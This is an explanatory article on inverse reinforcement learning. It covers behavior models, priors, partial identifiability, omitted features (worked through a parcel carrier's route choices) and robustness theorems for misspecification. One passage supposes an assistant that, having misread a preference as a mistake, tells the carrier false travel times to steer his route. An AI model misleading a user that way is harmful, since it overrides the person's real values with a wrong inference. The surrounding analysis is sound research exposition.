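# Which robustness results for inverse reinforcement learning cover omitted features

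## How inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent values from its behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and looks for behavior that earns a high score, whereas IRL starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng formalized it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is closely related to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. But according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on preference elicitation mostly deals with single decisions, while IRL deals with long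 sequences of them.

People want to infer reward functions because they are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can both drive competently but don't believe they could write down a reward function for "driving well". Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a well-known case in which researchers used recordings to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward function to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers.

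The demonstrator is the person or agent the algorithm observes. The true reward is the demonstrator's reward function, and the learned reward is the one the algorithm returns. The two can differ because the algorithm incorrectly models how values lead to behavior, starts with incorrect assumptions about which values are likely, or cannot represent something the demonstrator cares about.

### States, actions and rewards

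Nearly all of the theory uses a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A run through the process earns the return

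$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

so that later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return.

Most of what follows uses a toy example. Every hour Ana is either at home or in a café, and she can stay or switch. Switching always works. Her reward is 1 for each hour-long step that ends in the café and 0 for each that ends at home, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. Her best plan is to go to the café and stay there, which earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

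The theory also needs a score for single actions. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing perfectly from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

At home, switching scores 2. Staying for one more hour scores 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, because Ana can still go to the café afterwards. In the café, staying scores 2 and switching scores 1.

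*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the inference problem as a game in which you see a policy that some process computed from an unknown reward $R$, and must return a reward function as similar to $R$ as possible, in whatever sense of "similar" matters for the job. Real learners see a finite number of recorded states and actions. Skalse and Abate mostly analyze the limit of infinite data, where the learner in effect knows the whole policy, so more recordings would not fix any inference error that remains in that limit.

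### Three models of how values produce behavior

To infer a reward function from a policy, a learner must assume how the two are related. This assumption is called the behavior model, and according to Skalse and Abate, most current algorithms use one of three.

**Optimality.** The demonstrator only ever takes the best available action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

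This is simple, and plainly false of people, who make mistakes and act on limited information.

**Boltzmann-rationality.** The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and that probability rises exponentially with the action's value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}.$$

When Ana is at home, she switches to the café with probability 0.73 if $\beta$ = 1 and 0.95 if $\beta$ = 3. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the probability approaches 0.5. Mistakes happen under this model, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ the temperature parameter. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) write the same quantity as $\alpha$ and use "temperature" for $1/\alpha$, so the meaning of the term depends on the paper.

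**Maximal causal entropy.** Here the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the choice (how spread out the probabilities are) and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The policy that results looks much like the Boltzmann one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^S(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^S(s,a')/\alpha\right)}.$$

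Maximal causal entropy uses a "soft" Q-function, $Q^S$, which replaces the maximum over next actions with $\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp(Q^S(s',a')/\alpha)$. A demonstrator following this model accounts for noise in its later choices when it scores an action, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also chooses noisily but scores each action as if every later choice will be perfect. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveler who picks a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because the connecting route is only faster if nothing goes wrong.

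### Weighing reward functions against the evidence

Given a behavior model, a learner can ask of any candidate reward function how probable the recorded behavior would be if that candidate were the true one. This probability is the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time, so the probabilities of the individual choices simply multiply. They combine the likelihood with a prior, meaning the learner's probabilities over reward functions before it sees any behavior. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data $D$:

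$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\, P(R)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses about Ana, that she has the café reward above or that she has the reverse, with 1 for each step that ends at home. The observer watches her leave home for the café and then stay there twice. With $\beta$ = 1, each of these choices has probability 0.73 under the café hypothesis and 0.27 under the home hypothesis, so together the three choices favor the café hypothesis by a factor of about 20. An observer who started with odds of nine to one in favor of the home hypothesis would now give the café hypothesis a probability of about 69%.

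A maximum-likelihood learner drops the prior $P(R)$ and returns the reward function that makes the data most probable. Here it would pick the café regardless of the nine-to-one prior odds. A learner that picks the most probable reward function under a uniform prior gets the same result, because a uniform prior multiplies every candidate's likelihood by the same constant and so doesn't change their ranking.

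Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors for different situations. A uniform prior suits a learner that knows nothing about the reward in advance. Gaussian or Laplacian priors, which concentrate near zero, suit problems where most states have little or no reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits planning problems with a few valuable goal states. They also prove that when the demonstrator is optimal and the learner has the complete policy, Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, even though the algorithm has no explicit prior. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the point to most non-Bayesian methods, which in effect search for the most probable reward under some prior.

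*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that changing the behavior model changes only the likelihood. The Boltzmann likelihood has remained in use, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still pairs it with a prior, as Ramachandran and Amir did.

### The list of features

So far the candidates could be any reward functions at all. With many states that leaves far too many unknowns, so learners usually restrict the form. The classic restriction is a weighted sum,

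$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s),$$

where each feature $\phi_i$ is some measurable property of the situation and each weight $w_i$ is a number to learn. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward has exactly this form, with features known in advance and weights unknown. For driving, they suggest features such as whether the car has just collided with another one and whether it is in the middle lane. In one of their experiments, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, they divide the grid into 64 blocks and give each block one feature. The learner then has 64 weights to find, where a separate reward for each cell would have meant 16,384.

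The learner's feature class is the set of all reward functions it can express this way. Choosing the feature list $\phi$ fixes this class before any data arrive. If two situations have the same value for every listed feature, $w \cdot \phi$ gives them the same reward for every possible $w$. Suppose a driver slows down near schools, but the list includes only speed, lane and collisions, and the presence of a school can't be inferred from these. Then no choice of weights can make the reward depend on whether a school is nearby. Being near a school is an omitted feature, meaning a property that the true reward depends on but that no reward function in the class can express.

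A prior over the weights doesn't solve this problem, because it gives probability zero to every reward function outside the feature class, and Bayesian updating keeps that probability at zero whatever the data. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network allows much more complicated rewards, but the network still can't distinguish two situations that give it identical inputs.

### What behavior leaves undecided

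Even with a perfect feature list and the right behavior model, more than one reward function may fit the data. For example, Ana's behavior might also fit a second account, in which she gets nothing out of being in the café but enjoys arriving and hates leaving.

| Step | Ana likes being there | Ana likes arriving, hates leaving |
|---|---|---|
| home to home | 0 | 0 |
| home to café | 1 | 2 |
| café to café | 1 | 0 |
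| café to home | 0 | −2 |

The two reward functions are quite different explanations of a person. Under the second, the Q-values at home are still 2 for switching and 1 for staying. In the café, the Q-value drops from 2 to 0 for staying and from 1 to −1 for switching. Both drop by 2, so the gap between them is unchanged. All three behavior models depend only on such gaps, so Ana behaves the same under either reward function, including how often she makes mistakes.

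This is potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 for the café and 0 for home. Along any path, all the added terms cancel except the first, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The demonstrator's choices can't alter that amount because it depends only on where the path starts. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

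The two accounts of Ana give every observation the same probability, so for a Bayesian learner the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. This is called partial identifiability, where several reward functions predict the same behavior and no amount of data can distinguish them.

How much of the reward function remains undetermined depends on the behavior model. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among possible next states that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged. The same holds for maximal causal entropy policies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar result for entropy-regularized demonstrators beyond finite sets of states and actions. In that result, rewards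 can also differ freely in cases the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

Optimal behavior reveals far less about the reward. It can't reveal any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal, such as doubling Ana's reward for the café. Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$, that doubling would show up as fewer mistakes. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain an observed policy, because then every policy is optimal. A noisy demonstrator is more informative than a perfect one because how often someone makes a mistake is evidence of how much reward they lose by making it.

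Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate show that for the two noisy models, all the reward functions that fit the policy rank every policy in the same order, provided that the behavior model is correct and the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. A common response to the remaining ambiguity, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes, is to add constraints or assumptions until only one reward function fits. For example, Ng and Russell prefer the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. The algorithm can then return a single reward function, but its choice among the fitting candidates depends on the added assumption rather than on the demonstrator's behavior.

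### Copying behavior and learning values

Whether this matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks, each with its own loss. Reward learning aims to estimate the reward function, and its loss is the distance between the true reward and the estimate. Apprenticeship learning aims to act well, and its loss is the difference in value between the best policy and the learner's policy, both measured by the true reward.

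A learner that settles on the wrong account of Ana has no loss on the second task, because it goes to the café and stays there, as she would. But it misjudges whether she would rather start the day at home or in the café. If she likes being in the café, both starts are worth 2 to her, because she can walk over straight away. On the arriving-and-leaving account, starting at home is worth 2 and starting in the café is worth 0. Her behavior gives no evidence about which start she prefers, since she doesn't choose where she starts.

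Abbeel and Ng's guarantee belongs to the copying side. They define a policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ as the expected discounted total of each feature, so that the value of a policy is just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, then for every weight vector whose absolute entries sum to at most 1,

$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\pi_{\text{learner}}) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}) \right| \le \epsilon.$$

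The true weights are among those vectors, so the learner performs within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator without identifying the weights. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function. Skalse and Abate are concerned with the other use, learning a person's actual preferences, for which a reward function that only reproduces the right behavior is not enough.

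## Telling apart a wrong behavior model, a wrong prior and an omitted feature

Each of the three errors affects a different part of Bayesian inference. A wrong behavior model makes the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ wrong. A wrong prior $P(R)$ gives the true reward far less probability than some incorrect reward. When a feature is missing, the true reward is not among the candidates $R$.

Asking what would fix the error, assuming the learner has the other two parts right, helps identify which error it is.

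| Error | What it corrupts | Would more data cure it? | Would a truer account of human choice cure it? | Can the learner express the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong behavior model | the likelihood | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong prior | the prior | yes, if the data bear on the weight in question | no | yes |
| Omitted feature | the set of candidates | no | no | no |

### The carrier's routes

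Suppose a carrier can take any of three routes to drive parcels from one village to another. His true reward is −1 for each minute of the trip and −3 for each animal he disturbs.

| Route | Minutes | Animals disturbed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Road | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Meadow | 8 | 1 | −11 |

He never has all three to choose from. On some days floods close the meadow and he picks between motorway and road, and on other days roadworks close the motorway and he picks between road and meadow. He is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature parameter $\beta$ of 1. Nothing follows the choice, so the Q-value of a route is just its reward, and the probability that he takes route A over route B depends only on the gap between them:

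$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_A - R_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

He takes the motorway over the road 98.2% of the time because it scores 4 higher, but he takes the road over the meadow 73.1% of the time because it scores only 1 higher.

### When the learner misjudges how the carrier chooses

A learner that has both features but assumes $\beta = 2$ treats choices as twice as sensitive to reward as they really are. It therefore infers smaller reward gaps from the same behavior, 2 between motorway and road and 0.5 between road and meadow. These gaps correspond to weights of −0.5 per minute and −1.5 per animal, half the true values.

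Observing more trips would not correct the halved weights, because together with $\beta$ = 2 they reproduce the carrier's behavior perfectly. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would correct them, but for most purposes this is unnecessary, since halving every reward leaves all routes in the same order, including routes the carrier has never driven. The error would matter if someone used the weights to weigh the carrier's time against something outside the model, such as money.

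Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of error in general terms. Let $g$ be the process that really turns a reward function into behavior, and $f$ the learner's model of that process. With unlimited data the learner settles on a reward function $R_H$ for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^\star),$$

where $R^\star$ is the true reward. They call the model misspecified if $f$ differs from $g$. Here $f$ is the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ = 2, $g$ is the same model with $\beta$ = 1, and solving the equation gives the halved weights. They also prove that a wrong temperature parameter never changes the Boltzmann learner's ordering of policies. Restrictions on the set of reward functions, and priors over that set, are separate topics in their paper. So when they write "misspecification", they mean the behavior model.

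Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word more broadly, for any case where the true model lies outside the family that the learner considers. That would include an omitted feature. But the cases they work through are all about the behavior model. They sort them by what the learner gets wrong about the demonstrator:

- **Actions.** If the learner thinks someone could have done a thing that was in fact impossible for them, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to do it.
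- **Information.** Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew this will look for some other reason for the trip, such as a liking for walks.
- **Long-term plans.** Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions.

Steinhardt and Evans do not list a wrong prior or a missing feature among the sources of error, though they say there are likely others.

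One of their examples shows how badly the "more data" test can fail when the behavior model is wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner tries to infer how much she values finishing, assuming that she is optimal apart from some unknown amount of noise. After she has put the task off for six days, the learner is very confident that finishing isn't worth a day's work to her. When she finally does it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner sees the same nine days and differs only in its behavior model, which allows for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate effort and rewards. This learner never becomes confident that she doesn't care about finishing.

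A fair amount of work has gone into better behavior models. Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper lists models with hyperbolic discounting and with sensitivity to risk, and it cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the behavior model improves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, tested this with ten volunteers, who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the volunteers. As they moved the learner's behavior model step by step from near-optimal play toward this human policy, the learner's error about the reward fell. The only unknown in that reward was the position of the landing pad, which the learner was already searching over. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a more accurate behavior model reduces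 the error caused by a wrong one, but it didn't test rewards the learner can't express.

### When the prior is wrong, or the data are about something else

A learner with both features and the right temperature parameter can still have a wrong prior, such as one that heavily favors carriers who don't care about animals. Such a carrier would usually take the meadow, which is two minutes faster than the road, but this carrier usually takes the road. Each batch of road-or-meadow days is therefore evidence against the prior, and enough of them will overturn it if it gave the true weight any probability above zero.

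On motorway-or-road days, neither route has any animals on it, so no number of these choices can move the learner's beliefs about animals away from its prior, as with the two accounts of Ana. This can look a lot like an omitted feature, because the learner has a lot of data and still has not learned that the carrier minds disturbing animals. But here a few days of the other kind of choice would fix the problem.

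Some recent robotics work tries to detect features that the demonstrations leave underspecified, meaning that the demonstrations don't settle how much weight those features deserve. In the simulations of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee should avoid a laptop and a person, stay close to the table and not spill. It gets ten demonstrations that leave one or two of these features underspecified. The method uses the variance in the data to guess which ones, then requests up to five more demonstrations aimed at them, and its reward estimates improve. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also detects underspecified features, and uses them to correct the prior and to direct the person's attention when the robot asks which of two behaviors they prefer.

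Neither *Robots That Know What to Ask* nor *Asking Smarter Questions* provides a fix for missing features. In the first, the robot's list includes all four features that matter from the start, along with four distractors (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). The second assumes access to a candidate feature set. If distance to the table weren't on the list, a robot could not pick it out as the feature to ask about.

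### When the learner sees only minutes

That is the position of a learner that records how long the carrier's trips take and nothing else. It assumes a reward of $-w$ per minute and the correct $\beta$ of 1, and it has to find $w$. Its model says that he takes the motorway over the road with probability $\sigma(4w)$ and the meadow over the road with probability $\sigma(2w)$. If the data contain equal numbers of the two comparisons, the maximum-likelihood weight in the limit of infinite data solves

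$$4\,\big(0.982 - \sigma(4w)\big) = 2\,\big(\sigma(2w) - 0.269\big).$$

The left side is the pull from the motorway days, when he seems to care a lot about time, and the right side is the pull from the meadow days, when he seems happy to waste it. The two sides are equal at $w \approx 0.33$.

| Choice | The carrier | The learner's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway over road | 98.2% | 79% |
| Road over meadow | 73.1% | 34% |

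Both predictions are inaccurate, and the one about the meadow reverses the preference. More trips make the learner more confident in 0.33 but don't improve the estimate. Correcting the temperature parameter doesn't help either, because it is already correct. If the learner had assumed $\beta$ = 2, it would have settled near 0.16, and correcting $\beta$ would have moved it to 0.33, where it would still prefer the meadow.

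Under the learner's model, the average trip takes 7.77 minutes, the same as the carrier's true average. For one-step choices like these, a Boltzmann learner with a weighted-sum reward always matches the demonstrator's average on each listed feature. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee relies on that kind of matching, but the guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the learner drove the routes with its fitted probabilities, it would spend as many minutes as the carrier but disturb about 2.4 times as many animals.

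The weight the learner finds depends on the mix of days. With only motorway-or-road days it would find 1, the true value. With only road-or-meadow days it would find −0.5, which would imply that the carrier enjoys long trips. The weight becomes negative once road-or-meadow days make up more than about 81% of the data. A learner with both features would find the same weights from any mix that includes both comparisons.

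So far the loss is small, because the meadow is only 1 worse than the road. It gets large when the learner has to choose among routes that the carrier never drove. For example, one route might take 9 minutes with 50 animals, and another 10 minutes with none. The learner takes the 9-minute route, which its learned reward rates 0.33 higher. The carrier's true reward is −159 for that route and −10 for the other, so he gets 149 less reward. The learner with the wrong temperature parameter scores the routes at −79.5 and −5, and takes the 10-minute route, as the carrier would.

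Having too many features is a much milder problem. If the learner also recorded the color of each parcel, the data would push the weight on color toward zero. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds a similar asymmetry for a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features still achieves more than one that always obeys, but a robot with missing features can do worse than one that always obeys.

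### Is an omitted feature just a prior of zero?

Someone could object that the omitted feature is a prior error. If the learner with both features has a prior that puts all its probability on an animal weight of exactly zero, it will make the same predictions as the minutes-only learner, reach the same 0.33 and take the same route past the 50 animals.

This is mathematically correct, but no data can raise a prior of zero, so the "more data" test gives the same result as for an omitted feature. When judging a theorem, it makes sense to count a zero prior as an omitted feature, because a result about wrong priors covers this case only if it allows the true reward to have a prior probability of zero.

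A wrong prior and an omitted feature need different repairs. If the learner has recorded animal counts and the only problem is that its prior gives zero probability to animals mattering, raising that probability to one in a million is enough, because updating on the data will then correct it. Changing the prior doesn't help if the learner never recorded any animals, because the weight on animals has no counts to multiply.

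The field's vocabulary makes these errors harder to tell apart. Arora and Doshi list sensitivity to "prior knowledge" as one of the main challenges of IRL. Prior knowledge here means the choice of features and the transition function, not $P(R)$. They say they know of no method explicitly designed to depend less on the choice of features, but that maximum-entropy methods are less affected by it than others. That may be true as a comparison between algorithms, but it doesn't help with the carrier. His choices have only one step, so the maximal causal entropy model with $\alpha$ = 1 is the same as the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ = 1 and gives the same 0.33.

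Their survey also formally defines the problem of incomplete features. The reward is some function $\hat{R}_E = f(\phi)$ of a feature set $\phi$, and if the given $\phi$ is incomplete, the task is to find the features and the function that best explain the demonstrator's behavior. The survey describes "incomplete" only as meaning that the known features may not sufficiently model the demonstrator's preferences. Explaining the behavior well is also a weaker goal than finding the true reward. If the data cover only motorway-or-road days, for example, minutes explain everything the carrier does, so a reward based only on minutes would meet this goal even if it weren't the true reward.

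The methods they list under this definition build new features out of simpler ones. One of them searches for useful combinations of yes-or-no properties. If the learner recorded the type of terrain and the month, such a method might come up with "meadow in spring", which could track the animals well enough. In that case the learner can express something close to the true reward, and the feature was only missing from the initial list. A learner that has only a clock cannot build such a feature. Arora and Doshi likewise note that all these methods apply only where the feature space is rich enough to express the reward satisfactorily.

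### Is the carrier irrational?

The minutes-only learner could also make the carrier appear to be a much noisier decision-maker than he is. Its fit depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the weight on minutes, so if the weight is fixed at its true size of 1, the learner will estimate $\beta \approx 0.33$.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this effect as a warning sign. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table, but the robot's candidate rewards don't include distance to the table. Ordinary Bayesian methods compare the candidates with one another without testing whether any of them is correct. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate $\beta$ along with the reward, and they take a low $\beta$ for every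 candidate as a sign that the true reward is missing.

The idea is sensible, but a low $\beta$ doesn't identify the error that caused it. The learner that watched Alice also attributed her behavior to noise, although its features were fine and the error was in its behavior model. A missing feature also doesn't always produce a low $\beta$. Bobu and colleagues point out that when the robot's candidates explain the person's input fairly well, the robot will mistake the missing feature for slight noise.

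If the carrier cares only about minutes, noise alone cannot explain his choices. Under the Boltzmann model with any positive $\beta$, people take the better of two options more than half the time, but he takes the meadow, which would be the better option, just 27% of the time. A more elaborate behavior model can explain this. Suppose he cares only about minutes, at −1 each with $\beta$ = 1, but mistakenly believes that the meadow takes 11 minutes. Then he would take the road over the meadow with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73.1%, and the motorway over the road 98.2% of the time. This fits the data perfectly without assuming that he cares about animals.

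So when we test whether a better account of human choice would fix the error, "better" has to mean truer. An account that only fits the choices better may treat a preference as a mistake. An assistant that used this account would tell the carrier that the meadow takes only 8 minutes and send him that way.

Steinhardt and Evans describe the reverse case, in which a learner could misread a mistake as a preference. In their example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations but may be false, because he might be in denial about the risks or convinced that he would relapse. They argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data from such hypothetical situations. Skalse and Abate report a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann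 (2018) on learners that infer the reward function and behavior model together from a single stream of data. If such a learner selects the combination that is simplest overall, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data but get the values wrong.

The simplest way to tell the explanations apart is to ask the carrier how long he thinks the meadow takes. Watching him on days with two animals in the meadow would also work in principle, because his true reward would then have him take the road 98.2% of the time, while the mistaken-belief account still predicts 73.1%. But a learner that doesn't record animals can't pick out those days and would see only an average.

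## Which errors in the behavior model leave the learned reward sound

The learner that assumed the wrong temperature parameter for the carrier still ranked every route correctly. Skalse and Abate aim to characterize all the mistakes about a demonstrator that are harmless in this way. Their framework requires the learner's model $f$ to account for the policy that the real process $g$ produced, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^\star)$. Several reward functions $R_H$ usually satisfy this equation, and the framework doesn't assume which one the algorithm returns, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them. Such a guarantee applies to any algorithm that relies on $f$, in the limit of infinite data.

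### Two standards for a correct reward

Skalse and Abate use two standards for calling the learned reward equivalent to the true one. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The stronger standard requires more than ranking the routes correctly, because policies can be random. Suppose that all three of the carrier's routes are open, with true rewards of −6 for the motorway, −10 for the road and −11 for the meadow. Learned rewards of −6, −7 and −11 put the routes in the same order. But a policy that chooses the motorway or the meadow with equal probability has an expected reward of −8.5 under both, which is better than the road under the true reward and worse than the road under the learned one.

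The stronger standard fixes the relative sizes of the gaps. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistributing reward among possible next states without changing any action's expected reward, and multiplying by a positive constant. Both standards apply to a single environment, with one transition function and one discount factor.

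### The four conditions

Under either standard, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. A learner that assumes $f$ and watches a demonstrator who follows $g$ will then end up with a reward equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. In other words, the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
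3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is also one that $f$ can produce, so the learner never sees behavior that its model rules out.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different. Otherwise there is no misspecification to be robust to.

Skalse and Abate include the second condition because they don't want to count luck as robustness. Suppose $f$ assigns the same policy to two very different reward functions, but the real demonstrator never produces that policy, whatever his reward. The learner couldn't tell the two reward functions apart from that policy, but this does no damage because the policy never comes up.

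### Which demonstrators a model tolerates

A short lemma turns these conditions into a recipe. Provided that $f$ meets the second condition, it is robust to exactly those $g$ that have the form

$$g = f \circ t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad g(R) = f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ replaces each reward function with an equivalent one and $f \circ t$ differs from $f$. So the demonstrator can depart from the learner's model only by behaving exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. The carrier with $\beta$ = 1 behaves exactly like a carrier with $\beta$ = 2 and half the reward, so in his case $t$ halves every reward.

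For the proof, first suppose $g = f \circ t$. The learner then finds a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = f(t(R^\star))$. By the second condition, $R_H$ is equivalent to $t(R^\star)$, which is equivalent to $R^\star$. Conversely, suppose $f$ is robust to $g$. By the third condition, for each reward $R$ there is a reward that $f$ maps to the policy $g(R)$. That reward is equivalent to $R$ by the first condition, so we can let $t$ map each $R$ to such a reward.

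A behavior model can therefore tolerate errors only if its predictions depend on something that the chosen standard ignores. If $f$ predicts the same policy for all equivalent rewards, then $f \circ t$ equals $f$ and no error is tolerable. The Boltzmann model's predictions depend on the scale of the rewards, which the standard ignores.

In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate show that most sensible behavior models should depend on the reward's scale. If the predicted policy changes continuously with the reward but does not depend on its scale, then shrinking any reward toward zero leaves the policy unchanged. By continuity, that policy must be the one predicted for a reward of zero. This is true of every reward, so the model would predict the same behavior for everyone.

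### What the three standard models tolerate

Theorem 3.1 of Skalse and Abate's first paper covers a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality and only needs to infer a reward with the right optimal policies. The learner still succeeds if the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and gives the highest probability to the optimal actions and no others, however the demonstrator's mistakes are distributed among the remaining actions.

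For example, suppose that when all three routes are open, the carrier takes the motorway 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, because how often he makes a mistake doesn't depend on how bad it is for him. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta$ = 1 infers that the motorway is better than either alternative by $\ln 18 \approx 2.89$. If it has both features, it fits this difference with weights of −0.72 per minute and −1.45 per animal. It correctly concludes that the motorway is best, but its weights make an animal as bad as two extra minutes, while the carrier considers one as bad as three. Given a clear 10-minute route and a 7.5-minute route with one animal, the learner would take the second, but the carrier would prefer the first. The theorem doesn't cover this choice, because those routes weren't in the environment where the learner watched him.

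Some ordinary demonstrators fall outside the theorem. The carrier who cares only about travel time but wrongly believes that the meadow takes 11 minutes usually takes the road, which is the worse option by his own reward function. The traveler who usually picks the direct train over a faster route with connections is another example. Even if he follows the maximal causal entropy model perfectly, a Boltzmann learner can misjudge which route is better by his own reward function. Neither model can safely replace the other, although their formulas are very similar.

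If the whole ranking of policies must be right, the Boltzmann learner tolerates only a wrong temperature parameter (Theorem 3.2). The error can be any size and can depend on the demonstrator's reward function, but each demonstrator's temperature must be the same in all situations. Suppose the carrier has $\beta$ = 1 on motorway-or-road days and $\beta$ = 2 on road-or-meadow days, because he thinks harder when animals are around. A learner that assumes $\beta$ = 1 throughout finds the right weight of −1 per minute but a weight of −4 per animal instead of −3. It still picks the better route on both kinds of day.

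The maximal causal entropy model is similar. If the whole ranking has to be right, the only error it tolerates is a wrong entropy weight $\alpha$ (Theorem 3.4). If only the optimal policies have to be right, the lemma still determines which demonstrators it tolerates, but Skalse and Abate found no simple description of them.

The optimality model tolerates no error (Theorem 3.3). The learner looks for a reward under which the observed actions are exactly the optimal ones. If the demonstrator's actions are not exactly the set of optimal actions for the true reward, any reward the learner finds must have different optimal policies from the true one. This happens even if the demonstrator always takes the same one of two equally good actions, because the learner will conclude that the other is worse. Except in the case of one state and two actions, the model also can't recover the full ranking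 from a perfect demonstrator.

It is hard to imagine a person whose only departure from Boltzmann-rationality is an unexpected value of $\beta$. So for real people, these theorems rule out a guarantee of getting the exact ranking. They don't show how wrong the ranking would be, because under an exact standard any error counts as a failure.

### Measuring the error with STARC distance

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, keep the four conditions but replace "equivalent" with "at a distance of at most $\epsilon$". Euclidean distance between reward functions is unsuitable here because it can be large between a reward function and a copy multiplied by 100, even though both rank all policies the same way, and it is very small between a tiny reward function and its negative, which rank all policies in opposite orders.

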